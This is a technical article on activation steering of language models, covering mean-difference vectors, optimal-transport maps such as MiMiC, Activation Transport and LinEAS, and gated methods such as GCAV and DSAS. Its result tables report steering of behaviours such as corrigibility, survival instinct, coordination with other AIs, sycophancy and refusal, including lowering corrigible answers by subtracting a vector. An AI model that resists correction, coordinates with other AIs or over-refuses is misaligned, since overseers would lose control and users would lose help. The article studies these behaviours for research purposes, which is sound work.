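Nora Belrose derived a closely related result at about the same time, in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Belrose was studying how to erase a concept from activations when each text's label is known, so the edit could shift both groups. The smallest edit is again a shift along the difference in means, but it moves both groups' means to the overall mean. With equal numbers of source and target texts, each group moves half the distance. In the toy example, the squared distance moved averages 1.25 per text, compared with 2.5 when only the source texts are shifted.

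Belrose also warns in the post that, because the edit depends on the label, it can leave traces of the label that a non-linear classifier can find. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data were often better at recovering the concept than networks trained on the original data. The one-sided shift has a similar weakness. It makes the averages equal but leaves the toy source cloud twice as wide as the target cloud. This is one reason to consider maps that also change the spread.

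### If the labels are slightly wrong

The proof covers only the size of the edit, and a small edit could still be useless. A separate argument covers the edit's effect, at least for concepts that the model uses linearly.

Suppose the model computes a score βᵀh plus a constant, and a higher score makes it treat the text more like the target. Nobody knows β, and the model's concept may only roughly match the one that the annotators had in mind. In another 2023 post for EleutherAI, Belrose proved that if such a score predicts the labels better than a constant guess, then

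βᵀ(μ_t − μ_s) > 0

The difference in means is the only direction guaranteed to raise the score for every β that does better than a constant guess under the usual training losses. If adding it did not raise the score, the target texts would have an average score no higher than the source texts, and a constant guess would do at least as well as β.

For example, β = (−1, −1) in the toy model gives an average score of −2 on source texts and −1 on target texts, so the score tracks the labels. Moving an activation by (−2, 1) raises its score by 1, but moving it by (0, 1), which also looks like a step towards the target, lowers its score by 1.

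The proof guarantees only the sign of the change, so the score might rise by very little. It also doesn't apply if the model uses the concept non-linearly.

### Four ways to get a direction

Several well-known methods add a vector to activations and differ mainly in how they compute it.

| Method | Where the direction comes from | Where the edit is made |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition | The difference between two prompts | The first tokens of the new prompt, at one layer |
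| Contrastive Activation Addition | The average difference over many pairs | Every token after the prompt, at one layer |
| Inference-Time Intervention | The difference of class means, or a classifier's normal vector | Selected parts of the attention step |
| Representation Engineering | The difference between two prompts built around the current input | Layers chosen by search |

Activation Addition, the method Turner and colleagues used with "Love" and "Hate", pads the shorter prompt to the same number of tokens as the longer one, then adds the scaled difference in activations at the start of the new prompt. A single pair is quick to try but noisy. For one source text and one target text drawn at random from the toy clouds, the difference averages (−2, 1), with a standard deviation of about 2.2 in the first coordinate and 1.4 in the second. If the clouds are normally distributed, nearly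 one pair in five has the wrong sign in the first coordinate. Averaging over 100 pairs cuts the standard deviations to 0.22 and 0.14.

Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences in activations between paired prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer "A" and the other with "B", and the method reads the activation at that letter. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, with 50 new questions for each. One was corrigibility, which here means accepting changes that people want to make to the model. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was the exception, because its average probability fell from 0.63 without steering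 to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) edited the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. They trained a linear classifier on each head's output to separate true answers from false ones. The best classifier reached 83.3% accuracy, but many were no better than chance, so they edited only the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. They tried both the difference in means and the classifier's normal vector, its list of weights, as the direction. Since the method adds the same vector whatever the text, an operator can store it in the model's bias terms, the constants that the model already adds, so steering requires no extra computation. A gated edit can't be stored this way, because whether to apply it depends on the activation.

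Some representation engineering techniques also use mean differences. In the version that Rodríguez and colleagues describe, the program puts the current input into two contrasting prompts and takes the difference between the resulting activations. Each input therefore has its own steering vector, which takes extra runs of the model to compute.

### When the directions agree

Averaging the differences between many pairs of activations gives the same vector as subtracting one class mean from the other, if both use the same activations. A direction computed separately for each input matches this vector only if the concept shifts every input in the same way, which is the strongest form of the assumption that concepts are linear directions.

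The classifier's normal vector is the more interesting case, because it comes from the same labelled examples as the difference in means and can still point elsewhere. If both clouds are normal with the same covariance Σ, the best linear classifier has the normal vector

Σ⁻¹(μ_t − μ_s)

The inverse covariance shrinks the coordinates that vary a lot within each group, since they are less reliable for telling the groups apart. The resulting direction matches the difference in means only when the activations in each group spread equally in all directions, or when the difference in means lies along one of the axes of the ellipse they form.

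In the toy example, the average of the two covariances is diag(2.5, 1), which gives a normal vector of (−0.8, 1), about 25 degrees away from (−2, 1). Adding this vector to the source mean gives (1.2, 1), which matches the target mean in the second coordinate but is still far from it in the first. Giving the first coordinate less weight helps the classifier because that coordinate varies more, but the source and target texts also differ there, so an edit meant to imitate the target texts has to change it.

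Li and colleagues compared the directions on LLaMA 7B (2023), using TruthfulQA. A model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" to everything, so they multiplied the truthfulness score by a score for informativeness. The unedited model scored 30.5%. A random direction gave 31.2%, the classifier's normal vector 34.8% and the difference in means 42.3%, each at its best strength. The difference in means also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than the normal vector did. Li and colleagues note that the difference in means tolerates stronger edits, which could account for part of its higher score.

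*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Across six target behaviours, the difference in means did better on three, the classifier's normal vector did better on one, and they tied on two. The difference in means is probably the better default, but by less than the LLaMA result suggests.

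### Steering strength

With a steering strength α, the map becomes

f(h) = h + α(μ_t − μ_s)

Setting α = 1 moves the source average onto the target average, and the proof supports this value. In the toy example, α = 2 moves the source average past the target, to (−2, 2). In practice, people search for a value of α that works. Turner and colleagues usually searched values from 3 to 20 and layers 6 to 24.

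A steering strength that works at one layer can fail at another because activation vectors grow roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer. An edit of a given length may be overwhelming at layer 5 and barely noticeable at layer 25. For a vector normal to a classifier's boundary, a strength of 1 is also arbitrary, since multiplying the classifier's weights and threshold by ten changes the vector's length but none of the classifier's decisions. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours, so the vectors no longer reflect the original distance between the means.

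Li and colleagues measure steering strength in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction, which makes the values more comparable between heads. They had no theoretical argument for a best value and settled on 15 in their main search. The combined score for truth and informativeness rose with strength up to a point and then fell.

The effect also depends on the layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with the same multiplier, picked the best layer, and then varied the multiplier. They acknowledge that using the same multiplier may have favoured some layers unfairly. The best layer was 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one. The vector from layer 13 also worked at other layers, and even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. *Scaling laws for activation steering with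 Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) repeated the sweep over every layer for each of three model sizes, up to 70 billion parameters.

Steering too strongly damages the text. Turner and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to continue positive film reviews negatively. The share of negative continuations rose from 20.7% to 39.5%, but perplexity rose from 17.2 to 29.2. Prompting the model for the opposite sentiment reached only 26.5%, with perplexity almost unchanged at 17.9.

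Rodríguez and colleagues propose a strength λ that runs from 0 to 1 and blends the unedited activation with the fully edited one:

(1 − λ)h + λf(h)

They argue that a bounded strength λ is easier to interpret than an unbounded multiplier and carries over better between models and layers. For a plain shift, though, the formula simplifies to h + λ(μ_t − μ_s), so λ still just multiplies the difference in means. The bound adds a fixed meaning for λ = 1, where the mean of the shifted activations matches the target mean. This holds only if the vector μ_t − μ_s has kept its original length.

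No single strength can suit every text. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes Contrastive Activation Addition for applying a fixed shift regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. In the toy model, a strength of 1 moves the source activation (4, 1) to (2, 2), which is still to the right of the target mean, but moves (0, 0) to (−2, 1), which is well to the left of it. A greater strength would improve the first result but worsen the second.

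### Removing noise from the vector

Zhao and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to try to remove irrelevant features from the difference in means. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The dictionary they used for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 entries, called latents. Each latent j has a fixed vector w_j and a number that measures how strongly it is present in a given activation.

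They run both sets of examples through the autoencoder, average each latent over the source and over the target, and keep the k latents whose averages differ most. They set the rest to zero, rebuild the activations and compute the steering vector from these. The autoencoder never reproduces an activation perfectly, so they also add back what it missed. Because the rebuilding step is a plain sum, the new difference in means is

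v = Σ (target average of j − source average of j) w_j + r

where the sum runs over the k latents they kept and r is the difference in what the autoencoder missed. The method therefore deletes the many small terms from the original vector and keeps the large ones. This helps if the noise consists of small differences. A confound such as answer format can produce a large difference, and the method would keep it.

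The researchers used 50 prompts per behaviour and counted how many more outputs showed the behaviour with steering than without. The table gives this increase as a percentage of the prompts, so one prompt equals 2 percentage points.

| Behaviour | Plain difference in means | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 38 | 46 | 40 | 36 | 40 |
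| Refusal | 34 | 32 | 30 | 26 | 28 |
| Sycophancy | 16 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 22 |
| Survival instinct | 14 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Corrigibility | 14 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Average | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |

Denoising helps on five of the six behaviours, by 4 to 10 points, when the best k is used for each. But an operator wouldn't know the best k in advance. With k fixed at 1,000, the average gain is under 4 points, or 11 more successes in 300 prompts. The paper's margins of more than 10 points on two behaviours appear only when a denoised vector of one kind is compared with a plain vector of the other kind. For the classifier's normal vector, denoising lowers the average at every k, from 17.3 to between 12.3 and 16.3.

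Zhao and colleagues also tested their explanation by amplifying the discarded latents, and steering generally got worse. This is consistent with those latents being noise, but amplifying almost anything irrelevant would probably have made steering worse too. All the Llama tests used layer 25 of 32, much deeper than the layers that worked best for Wang and colleagues in the same model. The benefit of denoising might differ at those earlier layers. Denoising also requires a sparse autoencoder trained on the model being steered, and many models don't have one.

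## Matching the spread of the target as well as its mean

Mean matching removes only the difference in means between source and target activations. In the toy example, the source activation (4, 1) is as far to the right of the target mean after the shift as it was to the right of the source mean before it. That distance is one standard deviation for source texts but two for target texts, so the activation of a fairly ordinary source text becomes one that would be unusual for a target text. If both sets of activations are normally distributed, about 32% of shifted source activations are at least that far from the target mean in either direction along the first coordinate, compared with about 5% of real target activations.

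The layers above the edit learned to process the activations that the model normally produces. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a constant shift can push activations outside their normal range, which weakens the steering and damages the model's other abilities. They also found that the standard deviations of individual activation coordinates in Gemma 2 2B differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences.

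### Mean and covariance matching

Singh and colleagues propose a second steering map, which gives the source activations the target's covariance as well as its mean. They call it MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". Like the shift, it has the form f(h) = Wh + b and applies only to source activations, but W is no longer the identity:

W = Σ_s^(−1/2) (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_s^(−1/2)

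b = μ_t − Wμ_s

Here Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and Σ^(−1/2) is its inverse. The formula therefore works only if the source covariance has full rank.

For a diagonal matrix, taking the square root just means taking the root of each diagonal entry. In the toy example, Σ_s^(1/2) is diag(2, 1) and Σ_t is diag(1, 1). The bracket is then diag(4, 1), with square root diag(2, 1), and multiplying by diag(1/2, 1) on both sides gives

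W = diag(1/2, 1) and b = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1)

The activation (4, 1) now moves to (1, 2), one standard deviation to the right of the target mean and one above it. It started in the same position relative to the source mean, measured in source standard deviations.

To check the formula in general, note that an affine map turns the covariance Σ_s into WΣ_sWᵀ. Write M for the middle factor, (Σ_s^(1/2) Σ_t Σ_s^(1/2))^(1/2). Then

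WΣ_sWᵀ = Σ_s^(−1/2) M M Σ_s^(−1/2) = Σ_t

as required. Matching the covariance also means that two texts from the same group are, on average, as far apart as two texts from different groups, which matters for the biographies.

Matching the spread as well requires moving the activations further. The plain shift moves the toy activations by an average squared distance of 5, while this map moves them by 6 because it also has to shrink the source cloud to half its width.

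### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Gaspard Monge posed the original problem, about moving a heap of earth, in 1781. For activations, the two distributions are the source and target clouds, and movement is usually measured as the average squared distance the activations move. The square root of the smallest possible average is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the clouds.

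Finding the best map is hard for most pairs of distributions, but there is an exact solution when both are normal (Gaussian). A Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance, so any affine map that matches both turns the source distribution into the target. The best of these maps is the one that moves activations the least on average.

The cost of an affine map that matches the means was ‖μ_t − μ_s‖² + tr((W − I)Σ_s(W − I)ᵀ). Expanding the second term, and using the requirement that WΣ_sWᵀ = Σ_t, gives

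cost = ‖μ_t − μ_s‖² + tr(Σ_s) + tr(Σ_t) − 2 tr(WΣ_s)

The data determine every term except the last, so the best W maximizes tr(WΣ_s). This trace measures how closely the deviations after the edit line up with those before it.

Every W that produces the right covariance has the form

W = Σ_t^(1/2) Q Σ_s^(−1/2)

where Q is a rotation or reflection. By a standard result on traces, the largest possible value of tr(WΣ_s) is the trace of M, and exactly one Q reaches it. That Q makes W symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and the result is the formula above. In the toy example, M is diag(2, 1), so the cost is 5 + 5 + 2 − 2 × 3 = 6.

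Part of the result holds even though real activations aren't exactly Gaussian. The mean squared distance between h and f(h) depends only on their means, their covariances and the covariance between them, and the same upper bound on this last term applies when f is not affine. So for any source distribution with a full-rank covariance, this is the smallest edit, affine or not, that produces the target mean and covariance. The Gaussian assumption is needed only for the stronger claim that the edited source activations have the same distribution as the target activations. Without it, skewness or clustering could still distinguish the two groups.

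If the two covariances are equal, W is the identity and only the shift by the difference in means remains. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes that this shift is therefore an optimal transport map between two Gaussians with the same covariance.

### A gap in the published proof

The formula from Singh and colleagues is correct, but their proof doesn't establish it. They conclude that the constraints on the mean and covariance alone determine W, and that minimising the distance is therefore irrelevant.

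A simple counterexample is two clouds whose covariances are both the identity. The covariance constraint becomes WWᵀ = I, which every rotation satisfies. Setting W = I leaves each activation's deviation from the mean unchanged, while a half turn reverses it.

The toy example has the same freedom. The operator could rotate the source cloud after rescaling it, and its covariance would still match the target's because the target cloud is round.

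| Rotation after rescaling | Where (4, 1) lands | Average squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) | 6 |
| Quarter turn | (−1, 2) | 12 |
| Half turn | (−1, 0) | 18 |

All three maps give the source activations the mean (0, 1) and the covariance diag(1, 1). But the quarter turn moves deviations in the first coordinate to the second. If the first coordinate represented the topic of the text and the second its formality, the turn would change an unusual topic into unusual formality.

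Counting equations also shows that the covariance constraint does not determine W uniquely. For activations of 768 numbers, W has 294,528 more entries than the constraint has equations. This difference equals the number of free parameters in a 768-dimensional rotation.

The proof wrongly treats the problem as convex. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and any point that satisfies the first-order conditions is a global minimum. With identity covariances, W = I and W = −I both satisfy the constraint, but their average is zero, which violates it by mapping every activation to the same point. W = −I also satisfies the proof's first-order conditions, although it moves the activations as far as any permitted map can.

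*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) supplies the missing condition by describing W as the unique positive definite solution of the covariance equation, meaning the only solution that is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The objective of minimising the distance justifies this choice. Singh and colleagues also point out that their formula matches the transport map between Gaussians that Knott and Smith derived in 1984, and that derivation can support the result.

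The gap doesn't affect their experiments, because they computed W with Python Optimal Transport, a library that uses the transport formula. It matters more to someone writing their own code. A common way to match covariances is to multiply by a matrix that gives the source an identity covariance, then by a square root of the target covariance. This always satisfies the constraints but generally includes an unnecessary rotation.

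### Activation Transport

Estimating a full matrix W takes a lot of data. Activation Transport, the method behind the AcT baseline that Dixon and colleagues used, avoids this by treating each coordinate of the activation separately, with its own scale ω and shift β. Its inventors call each coordinate a neuron.

In one dimension, the optimal transport map, which minimizes total squared distance, preserves order. It sends the lowest source value to the lowest target value, the second lowest to the second lowest, and so on. Suppose the source values are 0 and 4 and the target values are 1 and 3. Sending 0 to 1 and 4 to 3 gives a total squared distance of 1 + 1 = 2, while sending 0 to 3 and 4 to 1 gives 9 + 9 = 18.

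Rodríguez and colleagues therefore sort the source values a and the target values b for each neuron, pair them by rank, and fit a straight line by least squares:

ω = Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)(b₍ᵢ₎ − m_b) / Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)²

β = m_b − ωm_a

Here a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th lowest values, and m_a and m_b are the averages. The values are paired by rank, so the texts that produced a pair may be unrelated.

Take A = (0, 2, 4) and B = (1, 2, 3). Both averages are 2, so the mean shift is zero and mean matching does nothing. The deviations are (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1), which gives

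ω = (2 + 0 + 2) / (4 + 0 + 4) = 0.5 and β = 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1

The map sends 0 to 1, 2 to 2 and 4 to 3, which reproduces the target exactly.

For two Gaussians, the slope would be the ratio of their standard deviations, σ_b/σ_a. The fitted slope is this ratio multiplied by the correlation between the two sorted lists, which is 1 in the example because A and B have the same shape. If B were (1, 1, 4), the slope would be 0.75 instead of the Gaussian 0.87, and the mapped values would have only three quarters of the target's variance. The fitted line therefore gives the edited source slightly too little spread whenever the shapes differ. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activations form a single peak, so the difference is probably small for most neurons.

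The method averages each sentence's activations over its tokens before fitting. In a toxicity test on Gemma 2 2B, MMLU accuracy was 53.1% without steering, 51.9% with averaging, and 48.5% when only the last token was used. But averages vary less than the activations of individual tokens, and the edit is applied to individual tokens as the model writes, so a scale fitted to the averages may not suit them.

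The layer-by-layer fitting described earlier is part of this method. It is a sensible precaution, but its measured benefit is small. With maps on the attention outputs of Gemma 2 2B, it lowered toxic output from 0.97% to 0.90%, a smaller change than the standard deviation between runs, which was over 0.3 points. As published, the procedure also runs the target texts through the maps fitted so far, so later maps are fitted to target activations that earlier maps have already changed.

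### The observed range

A few hundred sentences contain few extreme values, so the fitted line is least reliable at the ends. When reducing a concept, Rodríguez and colleagues edit a neuron only if its value lies between the lowest and highest source values they observed. With A = (0, 2, 4), a value of 4 moves to 3, but a value of 5 stays at 5. The rule avoids extrapolation but creates a sudden jump at the boundary.

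Limiting the map to a range of source values matters most when the source values are less spread out than the target values. The map's slope is then greater than 1, so without a limit it would push extreme values further out. In a toxicity test, the researchers tried ranges from the middle fifth of the source values to no limit. The full observed range was a good compromise. It kept the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text below 1 point, while removing the limit raised perplexity further. When the aim is to add a concept, they apply the map to all values.

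*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) uses a similar safeguard in a non-linear method. The method moves activations along curved paths, but leaves an activation unchanged if too few examples lie near it.

### A strength between 0 and 1

For a plain shift, blending the original and edited activations only changes the length of the steering vector. With a scale as well, the blend becomes

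(1 − λ)h + λ(ωh + β) = (1 + λ(ω − 1))h + λβ

so λ controls the change in spread and the change in mean together. In the three-value example, λ = 0.5 gives a slope of 0.75 and an intercept of 0.5, and the values 0, 2 and 4 become 0.5, 2 and 3.5. In the toy example with mean and covariance matching, half strength puts the source mean at (1, ½) and reduces the standard deviation of the first coordinate from 2 to 1.5. Each strength thus produces a cloud part of the way between source and target, and λ = 1 is the full transport map.

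If the theory is useful, steering should work best near a strength of λ = 1. Rodríguez and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma 2 2B towards seven concepts, including football, clouds and babies. They fitted each map on 700 sentences about the concept and 700 about other things, then tried strengths well above 1. With Activation Transport, the concept appeared most often at a strength of about 1, in a median of 87% of sentences, and higher strengths quickly made the text worse. The version that matches only the mean peaked at about 2.5. Inference-Time Intervention, using the classifier's normal vector, needed a strength of about 5, but its best strengths in the toxicity tests were 8 for Gemma and 3 for Llama 3 8B.

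This is reasonable evidence that matching the spread makes the strength easier to set. There is less evidence that it improves the result when each method is used at its best strength. On TruthfulQA, the researchers measured how often the model ranked the true answer above all the false ones, and both versions worked best at λ = 1. Matching the mean raised Gemma's score from 21.1% to 25.1%, and also matching the spread raised it to 26.0%. For Llama, matching the mean raised the score from 25.5% to 32.9%, and also matching the spread raised it to 33.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from matching the mean. For toxicity, the two versions did about equally well.

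### LinEAS

Fitting the maps in layer order lets each one account for earlier edits but not later ones. For example, the map at layer 5 makes the activations there resemble the target, regardless of the effect on layer 20. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering), which trains all the maps together.

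The maps have the same form as in Activation Transport, with one scale and one shift per neuron. Training goes as follows.

1. Run the target sentences through the unedited model and record their activations.
2. Run the source sentences through the model with all the current maps in place.
3. For each neuron, sort the two sets of values, pair them by rank, and average the squared differences.
4. Add up the results over all neurons and layers to get the loss.
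5. Use gradient descent to adjust every scale and shift, then return to step 2.

For A = (0, 2, 4) and B = (1, 2, 3), the loss before training is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. A shift alone can't reduce it, but a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 1 reduce it to zero. In a whole model, the loss at layer 20 also affects the map at layer 5, because the gradient passes back through the layers between them.

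Training with a single loss makes it possible to penalise unnecessary edits. The penalty

Σ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖b_ℓ‖₁)

adds up how far each layer's scales are from 1 and its shifts from 0, and it sets many of them to exactly those values. A second penalty treats each layer as a group and can switch off whole layers. In Qwen 7B, LinEAS kept about the same reduction in toxicity when it edited only around 1% of the neurons, and its MMLU accuracy improved. The number of training steps also matters. After 100 steps the effect was weak, and after 10,000 the model's general abilities had begun to suffer, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

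The clearest benefit of joint training appeared when they combined two concepts. They fitted separate maps for day, night, elephant, football and fishing on Gemma 2 2B, then applied two maps in succession and used another model to check whether both concepts appeared in the text. Single Activation Transport maps produced their concept 82% of the time, compared with 73% for LinEAS without penalties. With two maps, both concepts appeared in only 1.3% of Activation Transport's texts, compared with 16% for LinEAS without penalties and 19% with them. Asking for both concepts in the prompt achieved 17%, about the same as LinEAS.

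LinEAS is also less sensitive to where the maps are placed in the model. With 32 sentences per side and maps placed after the normalisation steps in DeepSeek 7B, Activation Transport slightly increased toxicity, while LinEAS reduced it. With maps placed on the same model's attention outputs, the two methods performed about equally on one test set.

### Data, cost and correlations

The table compares the three methods for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers. The storage figures assume 4 bytes per number, and the fitting times come from the LinEAS experiments.

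| | Mean and covariance matching | Activation Transport | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | More source texts than coordinates, or a stabilised estimate | Usually hundreds, tested with 32 per side | Tested with 32 per side |
| Fitting | Exact formula | Exact formula, 16 seconds | 1,000 training steps, 564 seconds |
| Storage per layer | 21 MB | 18 KB, or 37 KB with the observed range | 18 KB |
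| Multiplications per edited activation | 5.3 million | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Correlations between coordinates | Matched | Ignored | Ignored |

Storage adds up when a method edits many layers. For the 52 normalisation steps in Gemma 2 2B, Activation Transport needs 0.91 MB, while full matrices would need about 1.1 GB. With a fixed strength and no range limit, an operator can also merge Activation Transport's scales and shifts into a neighbouring linear step of the model, so they add no computation when the model runs. Limiting the edit to the observed range prevents this, just as a gate does for a plain shift.

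In Rodríguez and colleagues' LinEAS experiments, increasing the data from 32 to 1,024 sentences per side brought the toxicity scores of Activation Transport and LinEAS much closer together on three of the four models. If examples are plentiful, Activation Transport, the faster method, may be enough for a single concept.

To see what ignoring correlations costs, suppose the two coordinates of the toy target had a correlation of 0.6, with their variances still equal to 1. Activation Transport would fit almost the same maps as before, because the spread of each coordinate hasn't changed, and the edited source cloud would still be round. It would contain activations 1 to the right of the target mean and 1 below it. Each coordinate would look normal, but the combination would be unusual, because target texts with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one too. Mean and covariance matching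 would use

W ≈ [0.49, 0.21; 0.21, 0.91]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The entries of 0.21 carry part of each coordinate's deviation into the other, which produces the correlation.

A full matrix can help only if the estimated correlations are real. The formula divides by the spread of the source, so a direction whose true standard deviation is 1, but is 0.1 in a small sample, gets stretched ten times too far. With thousands of coordinates, some directions will almost certainly look too narrow by chance. Singh and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce their Llama 2 activations to 768 numbers before fitting the map. Abdullaev and colleagues derive the full covariance formula but leave covariances out of the method they use, partly because such large matrices are noisy. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), LinEAS also works better with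 a sum of separate distances for each neuron than with a joint distance that accounts for correlations.

Those choices show that correlations are hard to use with little data, not that they are unimportant. The main experiments on Activation Transport and LinEAS leave out mean and covariance matching, so they don't show how much the full matrix would add. The full matrix makes most sense for the biographies, where examples are plentiful, the edit happens at one layer and the activations have 768 numbers. With 32 toxic comments and dozens of layers, separate scales and shifts are more realistic.

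## Leaving target and unrelated activations unchanged

Adding the steering vector to every activation overshoots on text that already shows the target concept. In the toy example, the target mean moves from (0, 1) to (−2, 2). Adding the vector also shifts the activations of text unrelated to either concept, moving the mean for general text from (1, 0) to (−1, 1).

One solution is to test each activation and edit only those classified as containing the source concept. The other is to apply to every activation a map that has little effect on those without the source concept.

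### Gates

Singh and colleagues use a different gate for each of their two tasks. For the biographies, the gate is the gender classifier, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. They edit only the activations it classifies as male.

For text generation they use the nearer-mean rule, which needs no training and counts h as source if

‖h − μ_s‖² < ‖h − μ_t‖²

In the toy model, the activation (4, 1) is closer to the source mean (squared distance 2² + 1² = 5) than to the target mean (4² + 0² = 16), so it counts as source and the operator steers it to (2, 2). The activation (0.5, 1) is closer to the target mean (0.25) than to the source mean (3.25), so the operator leaves it unchanged.

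Expanding the squares shows that the nearer-mean rule is itself a linear classifier. Its normal vector is the difference in means, and its boundary passes through their midpoint. For a toy activation (x, y), the rule simplifies to 2x − y > 1.5.

Singh and colleagues found that the nearer-mean rule controlled generation better than trained classifiers did. The rule depends on only two averages, while a flexible classifier may learn details of the finished training comments that don't carry over to unfinished text.

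The gate's mistakes weaken the guarantee that mean matching gives when the labels are known. If both toy clouds are normal, the nearer-mean rule misses about 27% of source activations and wrongly edits the 13% of target activations mentioned earlier. For a constant shift, the fraction of the original gap between the two averages that remains is the sum of these error rates, here 40%. With a gate as accurate as the gender classifier, about 6% of the gap would remain. The missed source activations are the ones nearest to the target, so leaving them unedited may do little harm in text generation. It matters more for fairness, because a linear classifier can use any remaining gap.

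A yes-or-no gate also treats similar activations very differently near its boundary. In the toy model, (1.2, 1) stays where it is, but (1.3, 1) counts as source and moves to (−0.7, 2). The two activations start 0.1 apart and end up more than 2 apart.

Unrelated text is a bigger problem, because a gate with only two groups has to put it in one of them. The average activation for general text, (1, 0), is closer to the source mean than to the target mean, so the operator steers it to (−1, 1), as it would without a gate.

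### A strength for each input

The operator can set a separate steering strength for each activation instead of only switching steering on or off. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) does this with a method called GCAV, which finds the smallest edit that lowers a classifier's probability for the concept below a set threshold.

They train a linear classifier that gives each activation a score wᵀh + b and converts the score into a probability P(h) that the output will show the concept. The steering vector is the classifier's normal vector, scaled to length 1, so v = w/‖w‖. To remove the concept, they choose the strength α closest to zero for which P(h + αv) is at most some limit p₀. Adding αv changes the score by α‖w‖, so the answer is

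α = (ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − b − wᵀh) / ‖w‖ if P(h) > p₀, and α = 0 otherwise.

Suppose w has length 2 and the probability limit is 10%, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2. An activation with a score of 3 (a probability of 95%) needs a strength of (−2.2 − 3)/2 = −2.6. One with a score of 0 needs −1.1, and one with a score of −3 is already below the limit, so it is left unchanged. The strength shrinks continuously to zero as the score approaches the limit.

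GCAV gives every activation it edits the same classifier score. A mild insult and a death threat would score as equally toxic, whereas a constant shift would preserve the difference between them. That is fine if the difference is only in toxicity, but GCAV also removes any other information along the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested GCAV on Llama 2 7B with the 1,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They made the training data by prompting the model for toxic and non-toxic text with around 100 pairs of prompts. A second version of the method also discarded prompts whose answers weren't the intended kind of text. The table gives the average toxicity score from Perspective API.

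| Method | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.181 | 0.415 |
| Activation Addition, fixed strength | 0.162 | 0.403 |
| GCAV | 0.123 | 0.349 |
| GCAV, answers checked | 0.088 | 0.396 |

GCAV reduces toxicity more than Activation Addition in both models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varying the strength, because Activation Addition also uses a different direction, computed from pairs of prompts without a classifier. The strengths GCAV calculated correlated only weakly with the toxicity of the prompts, at 0.23 for the basic version and 0.15 for the checked one, so prompt toxicity accounts for about 5% and 2% of the variation in strength. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that more toxic prompts get stronger steering. That is true on average, but a prompt's toxicity is a poor predictor of its steering strength. The weak correlation isn't necessarily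 a flaw, because the classifier is meant to predict the toxicity of the answer, and some harmless-looking prompts do lead to toxic answers.

The same approach can limit interference between several concepts. If the steering vectors for "sports" and "formal" aren't perpendicular, adding one changes the classifier's score for the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore solve for all the strengths together, with a required probability for each concept. They gradually increased the strength for sports while requiring fixed levels of formality and positive sentiment. GCAV made the text more about sports and kept the other two properties fairly stable. With fixed-strength vectors, the amount of sports barely changed, while formality and sentiment varied a lot.

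### Teaching the gate about unrelated text

GCAV's classifier still compares text that contains the concept with text that doesn't, so how it treats unrelated text depends on what the second group contains. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a third set of examples, the control set, which the edit should leave unchanged. The control set can contain the same kind of text as the target if the target is broad, such as all non-toxic text. But it has to be broader than a narrow target, such as a few phrases for refusing a request, or the model may start refusing harmless requests.

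Their method, DSAS, uses the source and target sets to fit the steering map f, and the source and control sets to train a gate g. The gate is a linear classifier whose output is a probability between 0 and 1. This probability takes the place of the fixed strength λ when DSAS blends the original and edited activations:

(1 − g(h))h + g(h)f(h)

In the toy model with a plain shift, a gate value of 0.9 would move (4, 1) to (2.2, 1.9), and a value of 0.1 would move the general text at (1, 0) only to (0.8, 0.1).

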